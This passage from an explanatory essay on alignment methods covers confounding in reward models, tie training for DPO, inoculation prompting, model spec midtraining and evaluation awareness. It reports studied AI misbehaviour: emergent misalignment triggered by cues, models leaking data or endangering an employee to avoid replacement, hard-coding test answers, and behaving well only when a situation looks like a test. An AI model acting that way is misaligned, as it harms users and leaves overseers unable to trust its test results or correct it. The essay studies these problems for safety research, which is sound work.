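where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the chatbot itself to the choices with a similar loss.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives a causal graph in which the prompt and the responses influence how much a person values each response, and those values determine the choice. Predicting the choice is therefore a causal task. This is encouraging because the way people judge responses should stay the same even though a chatbot in training soon writes responses unlike those in the data.

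When people rate responses to their own prompts, who they are influences both the prompt and the rating. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics and prefer answers full of jargon. Suppose 80% of experts and 20% of other people prefer the jargon, and experts write 90% of the niche prompts. The reward model then learns that jargon wins 74% of the time on niche topics, but the correct figure for a patient who asks about a rare disease is 20%.

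Assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the confounding, but not the difference between the raters. With equal numbers of experts and others, the model would learn 50%, which describes neither group, so it needs information about who is asking.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of confounding on a dataset in which some prompts are requests for help and others are attempts to provoke harmful answers. Every pair of responses had one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In the most extreme condition, the training data contained helpfulness labels only for the requests and harmlessness labels only for the provocations. Three kinds of reward model all scored just below 55% when tested on the reverse, harmlessness for the requests and helpfulness for the provocations.

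Accuracy rose for all three when the training data mixed the combinations. Except in the extreme condition, it also rose when a second network was trained to predict the rater's aim from the reward model's internal representation and the reward model was trained to prevent this. The problem therefore counts as both a data problem and a loss problem when there is some overlap, but only as a data problem when there is none. The adversarial method also needs a label for each rater's aim, which real datasets usually lack.

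### Length, flattery and unlimited data

Reward models are known to favour long answers, an agreeable tone and flattery. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes these as shortcuts that correlate with people's choices in the training data. Using larger models may not fix this, since Tien et al. (2022), in *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that learned rewards were sensitive both to spurious features and to increases in the reward model's capacity.

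It is less clear whether more comparisons would help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar scored responses for truthfulness and for following instructions, and computed the preferred response from a fixed formula that gave instructions three times the weight. They then varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation in the test | Accuracy, negative correlation in the test |
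|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The original dataset has a correlation of 0.63, so the third row is close to ordinary practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider the loss of accuracy a statistical problem. Unless two features are perfectly correlated, some examples separate them, and unlimited data would include enough of these examples, so this counts as a shortage of data under the tests above.

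Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They analyse DPO for a model whose score is a weighted sum of features, some of which determine quality while others, such as length, do not. They conclude that if winning responses are longer on average, or if length correlates with quality, the model generally gives weight to length even with unlimited data.

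This general result has an important exception, in which both conditions hold but length gets no weight. Suppose the better response wins 80% of the time, whatever its length, and is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. Longer responses then win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and length correlates strongly with quality, so both conditions hold. But given which response is better, length adds no information about which one wins. The log loss is lowest at the true conditional, so with unlimited data the weight on length is zero. Moya and colleagues' formula gives the same answer, because the contributions of the two conditions cancel.

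The exception no longer applies if length does provide further information. This can happen because raters like long answers, because the model can't fully recognise quality, or because of how the pairs were made. For example, if a strong model writes every winning response and a weaker one writes every losing response, the strong model's style identifies the winner even where its answer is no better. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models trained on data of this kind became better at telling winners from losers without a corresponding improvement in their own performance.

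The two papers are therefore compatible. More comparisons help if raters judge only quality and the model can recognise it, but not if length gives the model information that its other features don't. Real raters probably favour length to some extent. Moya and colleagues mention such raters, although they formally assume that changing a response's length without changing its quality doesn't affect people's preferences.

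### Random labels for equally good responses

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in some irrelevant way, and a coin toss decides which one counts as the winner. The loss function stays the same. A model that favours the longer response in a tie is wrong half the time, and a confident error raises the loss more than a confident success lowers it, so training reduces the weight on length. Quality is equal in a tie, so ties do not directly change the weight on quality.

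Suppose raters choose the better response 85% of the time if it is also longer, but only 60% of the time if it is shorter. As before, the better response is longer in 90% of pairs. Adding enough ties to make up a quarter of all pairs changes the fitted model as follows:

| | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on quality | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Weight on length | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Chance that the longer of two equally good responses wins | 66% | 58% |

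More ties would lower the weight on length further. Ordinary pairs remain necessary because ties alone don't show that quality is good.

A penalty on length would work too, so a preference for long answers passes both tests. With ties, nobody has to know which irrelevant features the model uses, as long as some of the tied responses differ in them. This makes them more promising against flattery, which is harder to measure than length.

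A tie between two responses has no effect if the model already scores them equally. Moya, Matlia and colleagues derive a rule for choosing the ties that should help most, and a second rule that needs less computation and picks the ties where the model's preference is strongest. Both rules reduced spurious reliance about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a variant that labels ties against the favoured style, so that the average difference in style between winners and losers is zero at the start. This can leave a spurious weight on style if style correlates with factual accuracy across pairs. Another advantage of random labels is that they pull the weight no further than zero, whereas too many pairs in which the short response wins could teach a model to penalise length.

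A reader of the researchers' post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* objected that removing a correlation from the dataset seems like cheating, and asked how it would help distinguish good outcomes from ones that only look good to a fallible judge. The researchers replied that ties address the problem of models generalising badly from correct labels, not the problem of wrong labels.

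If careful judges recognise good responses more reliably than hurried ones, ties chosen by the careful judges will reduce the weight on features that fool only the hurried judges. But ties won't reduce the weight on a feature that fools both groups, because the careful judges would not recognise that two responses differing only in that feature are equally good.

### Goal misgeneralisation in a hotel recommender

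Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The safety worry is that a system might learn a goal such as appearing successful. While an AI system has few options, the best way to appear successful is usually to do the job well. If the system becomes able to deceive the people who check its work, it can appear successful without doing the job well.

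Moya and colleagues tested a harmless version with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. The descriptions also included irrelevant details, such as the size of the lobby and the number of employees, which had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value in the training data. The researchers trained the model with DPO and then kept, removed or reversed the correlation:

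| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The model trained on ordinary pairs did as well as the others in the familiar setting, so a test there would not have revealed the problem. The models with ties had more training data, but that can't explain the difference between the models in the last two rows, which had equal amounts.

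The model in the last row did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. This is unexpected, because a model that still gave some weight to large lobbies should do worse when the correlation is reversed. Perhaps the ties made the model give large lobbies slightly negative weight, or perhaps the test sets differed in difficulty.

In a separate experiment with a small neural network and artificial data, accuracy under a reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000, so a shortage of ordinary pairs is unlikely to explain the low accuracy. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%. The problem comes from the data, since adding ties largely fixed it without a change in the loss.

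It is doubtful that the hotel experiment shows a misgeneralised *goal*. A model that treats a large lobby as evidence of a good hotel would give the same recommendations as one whose goal is to recommend hotels with large lobbies, and lobby size was excellent evidence when its correlation with quality was 0.99. The model also chose the better hotel 64% of the time when the correlation was reversed, so it hadn't simply replaced quality with lobby size. One could distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal by telling the model that lobby size no longer indicates quality. A model with only a mistaken belief should then stop using lobby size to choose hotels.

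### Does a prediction loss reward influence?

Some people regard pure prediction as a safe objective, because a predictor only has to be right. Others worry that a predictor can also become right by making the world easier to predict. The loan example, in which the bank's forecasts affect defaults, allows a more exact answer. Let p be the predicted chance of default for the first group and h(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p the actual rate once the bank acts on it. The expected squared error is

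h(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − h(p))p²,

and its slope has two parts:

2(p − h(p)) + 0.2(1 − 2p).

The first part comes from how well the forecast matches the default rate, and the second from the forecast's influence on that rate. At the stable forecast of 75%, the first part is zero and the second is −0.1, so a higher forecast would lower the error by changing the default rate.

Ordinary training on a fixed dataset uses only the first part. The customers in the records have already repaid or defaulted, so the model's output can't change what they did. The loss therefore doesn't reward the model for influencing outcomes, even if it will later influence them a great deal. The same is true of pretraining on text, where the next word comes from the document rather than the model, so predicting a dull word doesn't make the following words easier to predict.

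Both parts count when someone selects models by their results after deployment. Suppose the bank tests two models on separate groups of customers, one forecasting 75% and the other 83.3%, and keeps the one with the smaller squared error. It will keep the second model, which causes more defaults, although nobody intended this. Reinforcement learning would have the same effect if the reward were the accuracy of forecasts that people act on.

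People disagree partly because some are thinking of a single round of training on old data and others of years of releasing models, comparing their results and keeping the best.

A model might also learn to aim for accurate predictions in general, and use any influence it gains to make its predictions accurate. The slope doesn't show whether a model has learned this. In training on fixed records, such a model would have the same loss as one that merely predicts, because neither could influence anything. The loss gives no reason to expect such a model, but doesn't rule it out. This would be goal misgeneralisation, and a hotel recommender is weak evidence about how likely it is.

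The bank can at least avoid selecting for influence by comparing the models on customers whose interest rates don't depend on the forecasts, for instance by charging everyone the rate for a 50% forecast. Then 70% of the first group default whichever model the bank is testing, and the 75% forecast scores better than the 83.3% forecast. But the best forecast in this comparison is 70%, which is too low once the bank acts on it.

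## Choosing the context in training and in deployment

A mismatch between the training conditional and the required one is usually accidental, but language model developers can also create one on purpose. A language model learns P(behaviour|context), where the context is the text already in its input, such as the user's question and the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). Developers write much of this text, so they can tie bad behaviour to a training context that users are unlikely to produce, or deploy the model in a context that accompanied good behaviour in the training data.

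### Text marked as good or bad

Web text contains insults, and a model trained to predict it learns to write them. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model afterwards. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used human preferences during pretraining instead. Their best method, conditional training, scores the text and gives the model the score as context. In the simplest version, every training passage starts with a mark for good or bad, and in deployment the input starts with the mark for good.

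Suppose 10% of passages are offensive, and a classifier marks 90% of the offensive passages and 90% of the others correctly. An ordinary model writes offensive text 10% of the time. After the mark for good, the share is

P(offensive|good) = 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 1.2%.

The model still trains on the offensive passages, so it can learn whatever else they contain. The mark depends only on the text, so it isn't affected by luck, unlike the high return that led a model to gamble. The remaining 1.2% are passages that the classifier misclassified.

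Conditional training reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten, even with prompts chosen to provoke it, and the models did as well as ordinary ones on other tasks. The method worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. For offensive text, a graph in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* shows this advantage whether the fine-tuning used 330 million tokens or 1.6 billion. The models were small, though, and when a reader of the post *Pretraining language models with human preferences* asked what would happen with billions of parameters, the researchers said they weren't sure.

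### Asking for the unwanted trait in training

Conditional training needs a score for each passage. Inoculation prompting needs only a description of the unwanted trait, and it works even if every example in the fine-tuning data shows that trait together with a wanted one. Two groups published the method in October 2025 under the same main title: Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. It has four steps:

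1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
2. Add it to the training prompts and leave the responses as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model with the usual loss.
4. Deploy the model without the instruction.

Training now fits P(response|question, instruction), but deployment uses P(response|question). The fine-tuning data no longer constrain this second distribution, so behaviour in deployment depends on how the model generalises. If the model already answers in Spanish when told to, Spanish answers after that instruction cause little loss, and training hardly changes which language it uses without the instruction.

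Wichers and colleagues sketch this as a formula. Training with the instruction changes the level of a trait in ordinary use by

k × (level in the training data − level that the untrained model shows when given the instruction),

where k measures how well the change carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a judge rates flattery from 0 to 100. The training data score 80, and the untrained model scores 10 by default and 70 when told to flatter. With k = 1, inoculated training adds 10 points, for a score of 20, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would raise the score to 80. In a toy experiment with 32 combinations of data, instruction and trait, k was consistently close to 1.

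The formula also explains why, when Wichers and colleagues tried to teach empathy without playfulness, the inoculated model learned little of either. Asking for playful responses had already made the untrained model more empathetic, so training could add little more. Teaching playfulness without brevity worked well because brief responses aren't especially playful.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They then asked about other subjects in English. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the results were:

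| Instruction in training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals | English in capitals, if told to be concise | Spanish without capitals, if told to be concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

Each inoculated model mostly avoided the trait named in its instruction, even though the two traits always appeared together in the training examples. But the model inoculated against Spanish wrote English in capitals only 35% of the time, and telling it to be concise more than doubled that share.

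A more practical use is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, which reduced the broad misbehaviour to nearly zero. The model still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent.

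Wichers and colleagues tested four other cases. In one, every training example was a program that hard-coded the answer to the one visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the fine-tuned model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. In another, restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambience always had high ratings, and the test data reversed this correlation. An instruction that described the correlation prevented most of the accuracy loss that the spurious feature would have caused.

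Instructions that drew more of the unwanted trait from the untrained model generally inoculated better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, no instruction to cheat had any effect on the untrained model, so this way of choosing an instruction failed. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at preventing a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers. Inoculation also seemed to weaken with longer training, and it made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request.

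### Would any fixed prompt do?

One objection, suggested by the table of Spanish answers, is that if every training prompt starts with the same sentence, the model may tie everything it learns to that sentence, whatever the sentence means. Removing the sentence would then weaken both the unwanted trait and the wanted one, even if no inoculation had occurred.

A replication of seven experiments from the two papers partly supports this. Sentences unrelated to either trait often weakened what the model had learned. In the insecure-code experiment, one such sentence considerably reduced the broad misbehaviour. Using a different neutral system prompt in testing than in training had a similar effect. Inoculation often suppressed the wanted trait as well, such as the French in a dataset of playful French answers.

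If the fixed wording causes the problem, varying it should help. Using thousands of rewordings of the instruction to be playful restored most of the French and raised playfulness only slightly. But in most of the other experiments the unwanted trait also returned, and with insecure code the benefit of inoculation disappeared entirely. These results are hard to interpret because rewording may also weaken genuine inoculation. The replication used weaker models and one training run per result. It concludes that fixed wording explains part of the effect, and that how much it explains depends on the experiment.

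The original papers contain evidence that it can't explain everything. In Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment, unrelated instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" did much worse than instructions to cheat. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but left out the sentence about errors in the code, and it did not reduce emergent misalignment.

Their experiment with two invented names is harder to explain by wording alone. They first taught a model to answer in German after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers, all with the prompt "You are Alice", and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same fine-tuning made it speak German as Bob too. The fine-tuning prompt was the same in both cases, but it prevented the model from speaking German as Bob only if the model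 already associated Alice with German. The comparison isn't perfect, because the first stage also taught the model to speak Spanish as Bob. A similar experiment, in which Alice wrote in capitals, gave weaker results.

If the instruction instead describes exactly the behavior in the training data, the model already fits the data before training. The loss can hardly fall, so the model learns almost nothing, not even the wanted trait. An experimenter who measures only the unwanted trait would wrongly conclude that the method had worked.

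### Where the unwanted trait remains

Inoculation changes the context in which a trait appears but does not necessarily remove it. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back the broad misbehaviour in models inoculated against it.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for such triggers systematically. One of their datasets included harmless answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as those examples. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this rate to almost zero in most training runs. Restoring that sentence at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Using "Never adopt any unexpected characters" instead also raised it substantially, although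 that sentence means the opposite.

In a small experiment by Bejjani, the instructions that inoculated best were also the strongest triggers of the trait afterwards, with a nearly perfect correlation. We would expect this if inoculation works by moving the trait into a context.

One change to the training data that weakened the triggers was having the model write its own training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When they later included the instruction with unrelated questions, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. A model's own answers already fit the instruction, so it has less to learn from them. The change did not weaken the triggers in every model.

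The other change was to include written reasoning, such as a remark that the user wants a wrong answer. In DeepSeek-V3.1, this reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. But the rate was still only 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the empty markers around it, so most of the improvement doesn't seem to come from the content of the reasoning.

Later work tries to draw the boundary between contexts more carefully. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the instruction as a learned trigger and trains the inoculated model to respond the same way with the instruction as without it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves inoculation to a stage before the usual fine-tuning. With this intervention, the misalignment rate after fine-tuning on risky advice was 0.21 instead of 0.49 on similar questions, and 0.17 instead of 0.41 on other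 questions. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

### Teaching the reasons before the examples

Context can also come from an earlier stage of training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, start from a developer's model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. The order of training is:

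1. Pretraining on ordinary text.
2. Midtraining on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.
3. Fine-tuning on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec.

In the toy example by Li and colleagues, the fine-tuning conversations express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or because they value American things. Li and colleagues wrote a spec for each explanation, midtrained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each spec, and then fine-tuned both copies identically. The copy midtrained on the affordability spec preferred affordable items in areas such as art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

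Bayes' rule suggests why:

P(value|examples) ∝ P(examples|value) P(value).

If both values predict the cheese preferences equally well, the examples favour neither, so the prior determines which one the network learns. Midtraining changes the prior. A network need not follow Bayes' rule, but the result is what the rule would predict.

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious case, in which a model handling a company's email learns that the company may replace it and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Midtraining and fine-tuning together lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations with written reasoning, lowered it to 48% and 14%. The fine-tuning conversations had just one question and one answer, so the good behaviour carried over to quite different situations. But the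 spec gave guidance on self-preservation, which the test measured, so it is less clear how much midtraining would help with a danger that the spec doesn't discuss.

The advantage may also shrink with more fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B with written reasoning eventually did as well without midtraining, and both methods came close to zero. Telling them apart would take a harder test.

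Explaining the rules made Qwen2.5-32B less likely to reinterpret a safety rule to justify a harmful action. The model did this in 20% of cases with a spec that only listed rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with an explanation of each rule.

### Conditioning on good circumstances

Developers can also leave training unchanged and choose only the deployment context, most obviously by adding a safety instruction. Wichers and colleagues used this as a baseline for inoculation and found that it made only a small difference in the restaurant experiment and a minor improvement in the one about agreeing with wrong answers.

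*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) is more ambitious. It treats a language model as a predictor of text that the world might produce, and suggests using the input to describe circumstances in which that text would be useful and safe. For example, the input could look like the first page of a paper by careful researchers who have solved an important problem, and the model would predict the rest.

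Their main worry is that the model may predict the output of another AI system, possibly a malicious one. Suppose the model expects 10% of future papers to come from AI systems, and the input promises a result that one AI paper in ten contains but only one human paper in a thousand. Then

P(AI author|result) = 0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 92%.

The better the promised result, the less likely it is that the author is human, so a more modest request helps. If one in five AI papers and one in twenty human papers would satisfy the request, the probability of an AI author is 31%.

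An unusual detail in the context may rule out one unwanted explanation of the text and make another more probable. For example, adding that the paper appeared ten years after a worldwide ban on AI is meant to exclude AI authors, but that sentence might come from a novel, a joke or someone testing a language model. If such sources are ten times as likely as a real paper from that future, the model will mostly continue with invented research.

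As with the clerk's stamp, the user writes words that the model has learned to treat as evidence of how a document came about. A model trained on many such prompts may instead infer, correctly, that a user made up the page. Its output would then not be the prediction of the real paper that the user wants.

Hubinger and colleagues recognise these dangers but still consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from such models. Their argument fits models trained only to predict text. It applies less directly to today's assistants, which are later trained on rewards, so their outputs no longer have to be predictions. Context can also have surprising effects in these models. Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misbehaviour in models inoculated against the effects of insecure code, but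 not in the original model.

### When a test is a context of its own

A safety test estimates P(harm|test context), and the developer needs P(harm|deployment context). In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues measured how far apart such rates can be. They asked fine-tuned models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without a cue that resembled the training data. The cue was a request to write the answer as a string in a programming language, except in the third row, where it was a remark about preparing a class:

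| Model and fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, no cue | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users request for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.4% |

The middle column is of little use to a company that sells a programming assistant. The last row is more encouraging, because later training on harmless chats removed nearly all the misbehaviour that this cue could reveal. But the researchers knew which cue to try because they had chosen the training data.

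Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, creates the same gap with a cue that is present in every recognisable test. Let b record whether the model takes its situation for a test. If its behaviour depends on the setting only through b, then

P(harm|test) = Σ_b P(harm|b) P(b|test),

P(harm|deployment) = Σ_b P(harm|b) P(b|deployment).

Suppose a model classifies 90% of tests and 10% of real tasks as tests. It never does harm when it classifies the situation as a test, and does harm 5% of the time otherwise. The measured rate of harm is then 0.5%, while the rate in deployment is 4.5%. A developer who knew how often the model recognises tests could correct for this, much as a hospital can correct for a diagnostic test's known errors. If the model recognised every test, the measured rate would be zero regardless of how much harm it did in deployment, and no correction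 would be possible.

This can happen even if the model doesn't plan to deceive anyone. If the training examples of good behaviour mostly look like tests, a model may learn to behave well in situations that look like tests. A model with the goal of appearing safe would get the same test scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two. The low rates after model spec midtraining also come from staged scenarios, and they carry over to real companies only if the model behaves the same way in both settings.

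None of the cues in the table mentioned testing, so the figures show how large a gap between contexts can be, but not how much of that gap evaluation awareness causes. An experimenter could measure this by giving a model the same tasks with and without signs of a test, assigned at random. The difference in harm would be the effect of those signs, excluding the effect of any signs the experimenter missed and left in both versions.
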